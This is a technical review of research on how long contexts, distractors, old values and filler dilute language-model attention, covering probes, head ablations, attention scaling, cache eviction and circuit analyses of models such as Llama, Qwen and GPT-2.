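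Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured attention in *When Context Changes*, after first confirming that old values of a variable caused the model's errors. They added unrelated lines to keep prompts equally long. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable never changed. When it did change, 331 of the model's 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. The position of old values mattered as well as their number. In dialogues about a user's preferences, moving a sentence that described an old preference as outdated closer to the question raised the rate of answers giving the old preference from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent.

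Attention was measured from the position where Qwen began its answer. Old values' share of the total attention on old and current values was 19.4 percentage points higher when Qwen failed, averaged over all heads and adjusted for prompt length. The difference was largest in the late layers.

This share sums the attention on all the old values, so it can be high even when the current value has the largest single weight. If five old values each score 1 point below the current one, together they get 65 per cent of the combined attention, but each gets only 13 per cent, while the current value gets 35 per cent. A head that copied values in these proportions would still favour the correct answer, provided the old values all differed.

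Newer models handle simple updates much better. With 256 old values and room for brief reasoning, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Models still fail when they have to work out the current state from a long chain of operations. On warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 when the prompt gave the resulting state. These harder tasks involve a long calculation as well as competition between old and new values, so they are weaker evidence about attention.

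### What the correlation leaves open

Guo and colleagues point out that their comparison shows only a correlation between attention to old values and wrong answers. The attention may cause the wrong answers, or an earlier layer could already have selected an old value, causing late heads to attend to it. An unusually confusing dialogue could also affect the attention and the answer separately. The difference is concentrated in late layers, which is compatible with all three explanations.

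Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the current value from the final layer's vector at the answer position. In dialogues where the model gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 85 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave 3 to 6 per cent. The vector therefore still held enough information about the current value for a classifier to read it. This does not prove that the model's own final step could use that information, or that more attention to the current value would have changed the answer.

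Gao and colleagues' evidence is less direct because they measured margins and accuracy at different shares of related text, but did not report whether the questions with the lowest target weights were the ones the models got wrong. The correlation between margin and accuracy could therefore come from something else that changes with the share of related text. For example, a plausible wrong answer in a related passage can cause errors in later layers even if the retrieval heads give most of their attention to the correct passage. The attempted fixes don't settle the cause, since filtering out related passages helped mainly by shortening the text, and lowering the temperature reduced accuracy.

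*MuDAF* (2025) provides causal evidence that heads of this kind matter. It identified the 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that best picked out relevant passages among several documents. Masking heads from this group severely reduced the model's scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, while masking random heads had a smaller effect. But masking a head removes everything it contributes, including whatever it does when there are no strong distractors. To test whether related passages cause errors by taking attention from the target, experimenters have to change the attention weights while leaving the passages in place.

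## Experiments that separate context length from competition

Adding text to a prompt increases the number of keys, may introduce strong distractors, and usually moves the target further from the question. Researchers disagree about which of these changes lowers performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length hurts even when nothing competes with the relevant text. Liu argues that length has almost no effect on retrieval and that competition causes the failures. Gao and colleagues found that shortening a text raised accuracy by about the same amount whether they removed related or random passages, until few related passages were left.

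### Hiding the filler from attention

Du and colleagues split each problem into a question and all the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence first and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler, either essays or whitespace, before the question. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programming exercises (HumanEval) and adding up three of 50 listed variables.

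The strictest version masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, but numbered the positions as if the filler were still there. The visible keys were the same as in the short prompt, and only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. The table gives the percentage points lost with 30,000 filler tokens.

| Model and filler | Variables | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
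|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, essays | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, whitespace | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, masked filler | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, whitespace before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B, essays | 66.0 | 34.2 | 20.3 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B, whitespace | 28.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B, masked filler | 34.0 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
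| Mistral-7B, whitespace before the evidence | 17.0 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 |

Masked filler adds no terms to the distractor sum, so the losses in those rows must come from something about the changed positions, not from dilution by extra keys. In the rows with whitespace before the evidence, the question directly follows the evidence, so the distance between them stays short. But the whitespace is visible and may compete for attention.

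Oddly, Llama lost more performance on GSM8K when the essays were masked than when it could attend to them. Mistral lost less with masking on all four tasks. Each experiment ran only once, and some results are noisy. For example, Llama's performance on the variables task with masking fell by 70 points at 26,250 tokens but by 50 at 30,000.

To check that the models could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them in separate runs to recite the evidence and the question word for word. On MMLU with essays as filler, Llama recited both perfectly for 97 per cent of problems at both zero and 30,000 filler tokens, although its accuracy on the questions fell by 24 points. This shows that the evidence was still accessible, but not that the heads attended to it while the model was solving the problem. Reciting is an easier lookup because each copied word helps locate the next one.

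Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the variables task, and GPT-4o lost between 1 and 7 points on the other tasks. But Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent. This is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so Claude probably often failed to answer in the required form.

### How distance alone can change a margin

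Rotary position embedding is one possible explanation for the masked losses. It makes each score a sum of terms that oscillate at different speeds as the distance between query and key grows. With Llama 3's settings, the fastest term completes more than 5,215 cycles over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a cycle (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026, *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*).

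Over long distances the fast terms behave like random noise, which can change which of two keys scores higher. A target may score higher than a distractor when both are close to the query, but lower when both move to the same greater distance, even though neither key's content has changed. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that the probability of such a failure approaches one half as the context grows. Masked filler could therefore shrink a target's margin, or make it negative, without adding any distractors.

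A trained head can limit this by relying mainly on the slow terms, but it then tells neighbouring positions apart less well. Wu and colleagues scored both weaknesses in 49 task settings and found that reasoning tasks suffered mostly from reversal and retrieval tasks mostly from insensitivity to position. That could help explain why Du and colleagues found large losses on their tasks, which require reasoning or calculation, while Liu's retrieval task showed none.

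### Neutral, masked and competing filler

Liu hid one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth in a longer text. The prompt ended with the opening of the same sentence, and the model had to supply the number. The experiment covered five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and 126,473 trials. At each length, the filler was one of the following:

- neutral text, consisting of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
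- the same neutral text, masked but with its positions preserved
- competing statements in the same template, each giving a number for one of 51 nouns

The loss is the log of the ratio of the correct number's probability in the short prompt to its probability in the long one. A loss of 0.69 nats means the probability has halved.

Visible neutral filler did almost no harm. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the median loss with random numbers was 0.004 nats, and accuracy with the three kinds of neutral text was 0.96 to 0.99. Masking the same text lowered accuracy to 0.48 to 0.54. With competing statements, accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the median loss reached 4.76 nats.

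The evidence on neutral filler is more limited for the other models. Three of them also lost almost nothing, but only up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens.

Liu concludes that masking is not a fair test of length because it creates gaps that never occur in training. In ordinary text, every position between the current token and an early one has a visible key. With masked filler, a head can attend to a few nearby keys, then nothing for thousands of positions, then the evidence. Visible filler put the target at the same distance without hurting performance, so distance alone can't account for the 46 points Qwen2.5-1.5B lost under masking. Masking may also prevent the positions in between from picking up useful information from the evidence and passing it to later positions.

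This is a strong objection to using masked filler to measure the effect of length on retrieval, but whether it also applies to reasoning is still open. Liu repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and both lost between 11 and 18 points at 30,000 tokens. The experiment had no comparison with visible neutral filler at that length. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 per cent without filler and, at 4,096 tokens, 57.5 with visible neutral text and 53.9 with the text masked.

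With visible whitespace of the same length, it scored only 36.0 per cent. Du and colleagues chose whitespace as the least distracting filler, but long runs of it can apparently lower a small model's score far more than random words do. Their whitespace results may therefore overstate how much length ordinarily lowers performance.

### Rivals that contradict the target

Liu drew the nouns in the competing statements at random, so some statements gave the queried noun a different number. These contradictions caused nearly all of the loss. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 nats without a contradiction and 1.38 to 3.24 nats with at least one.

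As in the secret-code test on Gemma-3-4B, nothing in a prompt with a contradiction shows which value is right. If a model was nearly certain in the short prompt and now gave each of the k + 1 values the same probability, its loss would be ln(k + 1). No other way of choosing would give a lower average loss, because the statements are interchangeable. The table compares this minimum with the losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

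| Rival values (k) | Measured loss | Even split, ln(k + 1) | Even split as a share of the measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 | 51% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 | 49% |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 | 56% |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 | 59% |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 | 55% |

About half of the loss, or slightly more, was therefore unavoidable for any reader of these prompts. Overconfident guessing would be enough to explain the rest, even if the target was at no disadvantage. A model that always gives one of two values 93 per cent of the probability and the other 7 per cent, and favours the right one half the time, has an average loss of 1.37 nats, the same as the measured figure.

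The same applies to long contexts. At 32,768 tokens, the average context contained 50.5 contradictions, for which an even split would give a loss of 3.94 nats. The measured median was not much higher, at 4.76 nats.

Statements with the same wording but a different noun had little effect on the loss. When Liu deliberately inserted up to five of them, their number explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variance in loss. A 512-token context had 0.8 contradictions on average, and each statement had a 1 in 51 chance of using the queried noun, which implies about 40 statements in the same template. Losses were still small in contexts with dozens of these statements but no contradiction. The heads evidently matched on the noun, so these statements were weak distractors despite their near-identical wording.

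Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of thousands of similar but consistent statements. Almost all of its evidence that competition is harmful comes from prompts that contradict themselves.

### Attention as a predictor of the loss

In each trial, Liu also measured the attention from the last position in the prompt to the target sentence, averaged over the eight heads that attended to the target most in the short prompt. Competing filler reduced this attention from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. The log of the inverse attention explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in loss, while the log of the context length explained only 2 to 8 per cent.

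The loss rose by 1.4 to 4.0 nats, depending on the model, for each unit increase in the log inverse attention on the target. It would have risen by one nat if the correct answer's probability were proportional to that attention. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This fits with the small trained models that stayed accurate after a moderate fall in the target's weight.

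Length was unlikely to predict much in this comparison, because the main analysis covered only lengths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, whereas the number of contradictions varied from none to more than six. Contradictions lower the attention on the target and also make the answer ambiguous, so attention and loss would correlate strongly even if attention had no effect on loss. Among contexts without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variance in loss, although the losses there were already small.

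Once attention was accounted for, the number of contradictions explained at most a further 4 per cent of the variance, which suggests that contradictions act through attention. But, as with the old values that Guo and colleagues studied, an earlier layer could have chosen the value before these heads attended to it. Liu measured attention without manipulating it, and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

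### Competing passages that leave one right answer

Distractors can be strong without contradicting the target. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues tested this in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), with prompts at a fixed length of about 1,500 tokens. Each prompt had a question, a 50-word excerpt containing the answer and 19 other excerpts. In one condition, all 19 were the top results of a keyword search for the question. In the other, they replaced 15 of these with passages ranked far lower. A filter removed any of the other excerpts that contained the answer.

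With only the excerpt containing the answer, Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 24.5 per cent when 19 related excerpts were added, and recovered to 30.5 per cent when 15 of the 19 were less related. The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B were 51.5, 22.0 and 26.5 per cent, though its 4.5-point recovery could be due to chance. More lenient measures showed clearer gains. For example, Qwen's output contained the right answer 9 percentage points more often when the 15 excerpts were less related.

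So competition does harm even when the question has one right answer, but replacing most of the related passages with less related ones recovered only about a fifth of the lost exact answers for Phi-2 and less for Qwen. Four related excerpts remained, and these may have caused most of the loss, as in the early drop that Gao and colleagues found. The less related passages may also have done some harm. The recovery was also fragile, since Qwen gave no more exact answers after the replacement when the excerpts were 80 words long.

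### Removing related or random passages

Gao and colleagues shortened the context from 131,000 tokens to 27,000, removing about 20,000 at a time. In one series, they started with 80 per cent related passages and removed only those. In the other, they started with 20 per cent related passages and removed only random Wikipedia passages. They ran both series on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with four question sets.

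Accuracy rose almost identically in the two series until 47,000 tokens were left. Removing related passages helped more only in the last step, to 27,000 tokens. By then, 3 per cent of the remaining text in that series was related, compared with 97 per cent in the other. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mostly by shortening the text.

The result is more surprising when we compare the amounts of related text instead of the percentages. In the series that lost random passages, the related text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. In the other series, it had fallen from about 102,000 tokens to 21,000 by the point where the curves separated. If only related passages competed with the target, removing random ones would not have raised the target's weight. So either random passages take an appreciable share of attention, or long texts do harm in some other way.

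A further experiment kept the related share at 20, 50 or 80 per cent while shortening the text. Accuracy again rose, by similar amounts for all three shares. The number of related passages also fell as the text got shorter. At a share of 20 per cent, the related text shrank from about 26,000 tokens to 5,000. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length, although Gao and colleagues describe it as doing so.

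Their full accuracy figures allow a cleaner comparison. A 128,000-token text with a related share of 20 per cent has about 26,000 tokens of related text, slightly less than a 32,000-token text made up entirely of related passages. The table compares the two on Natural Questions.

| Model | 128,000 tokens, 20% related, rest repeated sentences | 128,000 tokens, 20% related, rest random passages | 32,000 tokens, all related |
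|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0% | 25.5% | 23.5–24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 64.0% | 73.5–74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 55.0–55.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81.5% | 82.0% | 83.5–84.0% |

The last column gives a range because the figures come from two sets of runs. Differences of less than about 9 points could easily be chance.

The same test on the same prompts gave different results for different models. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 20 points with an extra 100,000 tokens, even when they were only repeated sentences. On the other three question sets, it lost 12.5 to 31.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 10 points with random passages but only 3 with repeated sentences, which looks more like an effect of competition from the random passages than of length. The largest model lost almost nothing. The smallest did slightly better on the longer text, but its accuracy was already so low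 that further distractors could hardly reduce it.

### Filler, task and model

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments used different kinds of text as neutral filler. One small model did much worse with whitespace as filler, but not with ordinary words. Random Wikipedia passages may share names or topics with the question. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions for Gao and colleagues' prompts that contained no related passages.

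| Model | Repeated sentences: 4,000 / 32,000 / 128,000 tokens | Random passages: 4,000 / 32,000 / 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 / 66.0 / 55.5% | 75.0 / 24.0 / 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 / 88.0 / 87.0% | 88.5 / 90.0 / 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 / 75.0 / 68.0% | 78.5 / 74.5 / 44.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 / 92.0 / 91.5% | 94.0 / 89.5 / 91.5% |

At 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B lost 10 points with repeated sentences as padding and 51 with random passages. Length therefore hurt this small model considerably, although Liu found almost no loss in another small model at the same length.

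The tasks probably explain part of this difference. Liu's prompts ended with the exact words of the target sentence, which should give the target a large lead over unrelated text. To keep 0.35 of the attention among 32,000 equally weak keys, a single-token target would need a lead of about 9.8. A target of ten equally strong tokens would need about 7.5, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues measured for easy filler. A natural question usually shares fewer words with the passage that answers it, so the passage's lead may be smaller, and the same filler would then take more attention.

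Performance drops more on tasks that require more than one lookup. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 86.5 to 70.0 per cent as the repeated sentences used as filler grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, compared with a fall of 2 points on Natural Questions. Even Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 85.0 to 69.0 per cent on HotpotQA when the filler was random passages, though repeated sentences did not lower its score.

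Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, found that when a task uses every item in the prompt, success depends more on the number of items than on the length of the text. They tested sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to classify or calculate up to 2,000 short items, then count or add up the results. All the models could handle the items one at a time, but with 2,000 items every model succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. These tasks have no distractors in the usual sense, because every item is a target, so the models' failures reflect the amount of work as much as any competition for attention.

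Larger models lose less accuracy as the input grows, but size isn't the only factor. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size, yet when the same repeated sentences were extended from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama lost 2 points of accuracy and Qwen lost 16.5. Du and colleagues attribute the effect of length to position biases that models acquire in training, which would differ between models. Qwen's heads may also score the target above the filler by a smaller margin. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations, and Gao and colleagues measured margins only in the two Llama models.

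## Interventions on heads and on the keys they compete over

Experimenters can test whether lost attention causes errors by changing a head's attention weights while keeping the text the same. Two of the simplest ways of doing this can lead to opposite conclusions about the same distractor.

### Removing a key before or after softmax

Suppose an experimenter multiplies key j's exponential term in the softmax sum by λ, which has the same effect as adding temperature × log λ to its score. Let a_i and a_j be the original weights of keys i and j.

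1. Key j's term makes up a fraction a_j of the sum, so the sum changes by a factor of 1 + (λ − 1)a_j.
2. Key i's term stays the same, so its weight becomes a_i / (1 + (λ − 1)a_j).
3. Key j's own weight becomes λa_j / (1 + (λ − 1)a_j).

Setting λ to 0 removes key j before softmax, and key i's weight rises to a_i / (1 − a_j). If the experimenter instead sets key j's weight to zero after softmax, key i's weight stays at a_i and the weights sum to less than one.

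The table applies these formulas to a head that gives the target 0.3 of its attention, a strong distractor 0.6 and everything else 0.1.

| Intervention | Target | Distractor | Other keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Halve the distractor's term | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Double the target's term | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Remove the distractor before softmax | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
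| Zero the distractor after softmax | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Suppose the target's value, at full attention, would add 4 to the answer's logit (the model's final score for the right word, not an attention score), and the other values add nothing. Before any intervention, the head adds 1.2. Zeroing the distractor after softmax leaves this at 1.2, so the distractor looks harmless. Removing it before softmax raises the contribution to 3.0. Zeroing measures only the effect of the distractor's own value on the output, while removing it also captures the effect of the attention it took from the target.

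Both outputs contain the remaining values in the same proportions, but removal before softmax makes the output 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as long. Length matters because the model adds this output to those of the other heads.

For a group of keys, a_j becomes the group's total weight. In the earlier example with 4,096 keys and a lead of 6, removing one weak distractor raises the target's weight by about 0.02 per cent of its value. Removing half of them raises it from 0.09 to 0.16, and removing all of them raises it to 1. An experimenter who removed the distractors one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they hold 91 per cent of the attention.

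Removing an attention sink can have the opposite problem. If the sink holds 0.8 of the attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by five, and a head that was nearly inactive starts to pass on information from the remaining tokens. Experimenters who delete the first token can easily mistake this change for evidence that the token carried information.

### The same head at two lengths

A head's effect on the answer depends on what it reads as well as how much attention it gives. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, calculate a key's direct contribution to the answer's logit as

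contribution = attention weight × what the key's value would add at full weight

With a target value worth 4 and distractor values worth nothing, the example head has very different effects in the two prompts.

| Visible keys | Target's weight | Contribution to the answer's logit | Factor by which it multiplies the answer's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.964 | 3.86 | 47 |
| 4,096 | 0.090 | 0.36 | 1.4 |

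The last column compares the answer with any word whose logit the head does not change. The head's parameters and the target's score and value are the same in both rows. A researcher who kept only heads that change the answer's logit by at least 1 would keep this head after testing on short prompts but discard it after testing on long ones.

*AdaRoPE* (2026) derives a condition under which a retrieval head's output stays nearly the same as the context grows. The target's scores must dominate so strongly that the effective number of competing tokens barely changes. The derivation also assumes that the query doesn't change, which is not always true.

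A low attention weight doesn't guarantee a small contribution. Gema and colleagues describe two heads that attend to the same words, where choosing by attention weight alone would select the wrong head. One gives the words a weight of 0.30, but its output has almost no bearing on the answer. The other gives them only 0.08 but contributes 1.3, so its value must contribute about 16 at full weight.

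### Removing retrieval heads

The best-known head ablations in long contexts come from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in unrelated text and had models repeat it. They counted a copied word for a head if the head's largest attention weight was on that word in the hidden sentence. They then averaged each head's share of counted words over about 600 tests per model, with 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions for the sentence. For between 3 and 6 per cent of heads, the average was more than a tenth of the words.

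When Wu and colleagues masked the top 20 of these heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, the model's average score on the hidden-sentence test fell to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. The heads therefore have a causal role for at least some of the context lengths tested, which ran up to 100,000 tokens. Because the scores are averaged over those lengths, they don't show whether that role grows or shrinks as the context gets longer.

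The scoring rule also hides this, because the score depends only on which key has the largest weight, not on how large that weight is. The example head would get the full score with either 16 or 4,096 keys, although its contribution is nine-tenths smaller with 4,096. So even when the same heads are identified as retrieval heads at many lengths, their contributions may differ greatly from one length to another.

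Which heads retrieve also depends on the text. In the same Llama model, 12 heads were active in every context tested, and the others were active only for certain words or contexts. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the set changes even from one generated word to the next. It also reports that ablating the heads active at a given step severely reduces performance, which suggests that other heads don't take over. Wu and colleagues found that when a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended to the first tokens of the prompt, which looks more like attention going to a sink than to a rival sentence.

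Gema and colleagues used a harder test, NoLiMa, in which the question shares few or no words with the fact that answers it. They ranked heads by how much the hidden fact contributed to the answer's logit through each head, minus the average contribution of equally long stretches of other text. To ablate a head, they replaced its query with its average query, which changes only where the head attends and leaves every key and value in place.

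The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 50 heads ablated. The intact model scored 0.401.

| How the 50 heads were chosen | Score after ablation |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the answer's logit | 0.000 |
| Attention to the hidden fact, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, on literal copying | 0.292 |
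| Wu and colleagues' method, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads, in sets of various sizes, left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the 50 heads with the largest contributions also lowered accuracy on other tasks that require reading a context. It fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which combines facts from several passages, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which tests reasoning over long texts. Recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed near their usual level, so the ablation did not just impair the model in general.

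This is strong evidence that the group is necessary, but weaker evidence about any one head in it. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B stayed the same. In Gemma 3 27B, choosing 20 heads by attention did more damage (a score of 0.118) than choosing them by contribution (0.369).

The evidence is also limited to contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, with all lengths pooled. The ranking uses only trials that the model answered correctly, so it leaves out the cases in which the heads failed because of competing keys. A head's contribution shrinks as the target's attention weight falls, so the trials with the least dilution probably have the most influence on the head's average.

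Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used ablation to produce training data. They zeroed the outputs of a model's retrieval heads, collected its answers to ordinary chat requests, and trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to those. The requests averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on a long-context benchmark improved at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, rising from 56.0 to 58.1 at the shortest and from 46.4 to 48.7 at the longest.

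This suggests that what the heads do in short chats overlaps with what they do in long texts. But masking the same number of other heads still gave about a third of the gain at 128,000 tokens, and the training could have changed any part of the model. The method helped Qwen3-8B less and Olmo-3-7B hardly at all, which Ma and Okazaki attribute to retrieval being spread over more heads in those models.

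### Changing the attention to chosen tokens

Ablation removes everything a head does, but in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) changed only the attention weights in an experiment on misleading hints. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly often switches to option B if the user adds "I think the answer is B." The final reinforcement learning stage of training made Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B more susceptible to such hints.

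Gupta and colleagues replaced the attention weights in six middle layers of the version from before that stage with those the later version computed on the same prompt, and did the reverse. They left all other computation unchanged. The swap moved each version 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's susceptibility, while answers to questions without hints stayed correct. They also scaled attention in these layers so that certain heads in later layers attended to the suggested letter as much as they did in the other version. Susceptibility again shifted towards the other version's level.

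The text was identical in every comparison, so the change in attention must have caused the change in answers. Guo and colleagues found only a correlation between wrong answers and attention to old values. The effect isn't confined to one layer, however. In Tulu, random sets of layers that included layer 17 moved susceptibility by 63 to 74 per cent of the gap, while sets that excluded layer 17 and the other relevant layers moved it by less than 30 per cent.

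These prompts were short and the model could answer most of them from memory, so the hint was not competing with a passage that the model had to find. Swapping a whole attention pattern also changes many weights at once, so it can't show whether the harm came from the hint gaining attention or from other tokens losing it.

*DySCO* uses query-focused retrieval heads to guide how it scales attention while a model generates text. The formula for λ shows how much scaling a head might need. For example, a target with 0.09 of the attention among 4,096 keys gets half of it if its exponential term grows about tenfold, which is equivalent to adding 2.3 to its score. But the guiding heads have to identify the target first. If they score a strong distractor above the target, scaling will amplify the distractor.

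### Deleting keys from memory

When a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Deleting a cache entry removes its key before softmax at every later step. Engineers usually do this to save memory and accept some loss of quality. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Each Token Count*, argue that deletion can also improve answers by reducing dilution.

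Let δ be the share of attention that goes to distractors. Suppose that deletion keeps a fraction ρ_U of the useful keys' exponential terms and a fraction ρ_D of the distractors'. Their formula for the new share is equivalent to

new δ / (1 − new δ) = (ρ_D / ρ_U) × δ / (1 − δ)

Deletion therefore reduces dilution whenever it removes a larger fraction of the distractors' terms than of the useful ones. If it keeps the target and a tenth of the distractors, the target's share of attention can rise from 0.09 to about 0.5. But when there is only one useful key, a method that keeps 90 per cent of useful keys on average loses the target one time in ten, and a deleted key can't be recovered.

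Bui and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained small networks to predict how long each key would stay useful. They then ranked the keys of all heads together, so that heads with more long-lived keys could keep more keys. Most keys don't stay useful for long. In one head of a vision-language model, only 13.8 per cent of tokens were still among the 256 highest-scoring keys for at least one query 4,096 or more positions later.

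On tests of reasoning about images and videos, an average budget of 512 keys per head gave 103.7 per cent of the full cache's performance, and a budget of 64 gave 81.4 per cent. On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, Phi-3-mini answered 76 of 264 questions correctly (28.8 per cent) with its full cache and 83 (31.4 per cent) with a budget of 1,024, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier version of the method, which gives every head the same budget, scored 26.1 per cent.

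These results show that models can do without most of their keys, but are weaker evidence that reduced dilution improved the answers. The small networks learned partly from reference answers, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. Zeroing the same keys' attention weights after softmax would remove the same content without redistributing that attention to the remaining keys. Comparing this with deletion would show how much the freed attention matters.

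### A list that outgrows the query's signal

All these interventions treat the scores as given and change how the keys compete. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), an early causal study of list length, found a case in which the query itself fails as the number of competing keys grows.

The starting point was a well-studied task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Several "inhibition" heads attend to the repeated name and write a signal that goes into the queries of later "mover" heads. This signal makes the mover heads attend less to John, so they copy Mary.

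To test longer lists, Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that named some objects, then named all but one of them again in a different order. The model had to supply the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

With two names, they could switch a mover head's attention from one to the other by moving the signal along a single direction. Longer lists needed three directions. They set the signal to each of 9,261 points in this three-dimensional space and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. Each position in the list had its own region of the space, and each added object introduced a new wedge-shaped region between those for the first and last objects. At around 9 or 10 objects, the wedges became thin and began to break up.

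Merullo and colleagues then set the signal to a region that matched the missing object's position. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. The improvement was smaller for longer lists. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

This intervention didn't change the prompts or the number of keys, so many of the original errors must have come from a poor steering signal. The experimenters used the correct answer to choose the region, so the result shows that the mover head could often pick the right object when steered to the right place, but that the earlier heads often failed to steer it there.

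This failure, unlike dispersion, comes from the scores themselves. The list's positions all share three dimensions. As the positions get closer together, the queries for neighbouring objects become more alike, and the target's margin over its neighbours shrinks. The result comes from one small model, and larger models may have more room for such a signal.

### Circuits retested on altered prompts

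A circuit is a set of heads and other components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the GPT-2 small circuit for identifying indirect objects still works when both names are repeated. They added "Mary was happy", and then also "Mary sat on a bench", before the final sentence. The circuit was thought to work by rejecting the repeated name, so it now had two names to reject.

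The table gives the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind. Nainani and colleagues tested a circuit alone by replacing the activity on every other path with an average.

| Times the right name appears | Full model | Implied probability of the right name over the wrong one | Original circuit alone | New circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
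| 1 | 3.48 | 97% | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 89% | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 77% | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better alone than the full model because the test had removed the competition between the two repeated names. In the full model, one inhibition head (the seventh in the ninth layer) divided its attention about equally between them. No path in the original circuit carried information about the right name's repetition to this head. With that information averaged away, the head gave the wrong name more than twice as much attention as the right one, as required for rejecting the wrong name.

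When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 components, with 10 or 20 additional connections from the repeated right name. They conclude that the circuit generalises well. Its components did stay the same, but the full model's lead fell by almost two-thirds and some heads divided their attention differently, so a component can remain in a circuit while its effect on the answer changes considerably.

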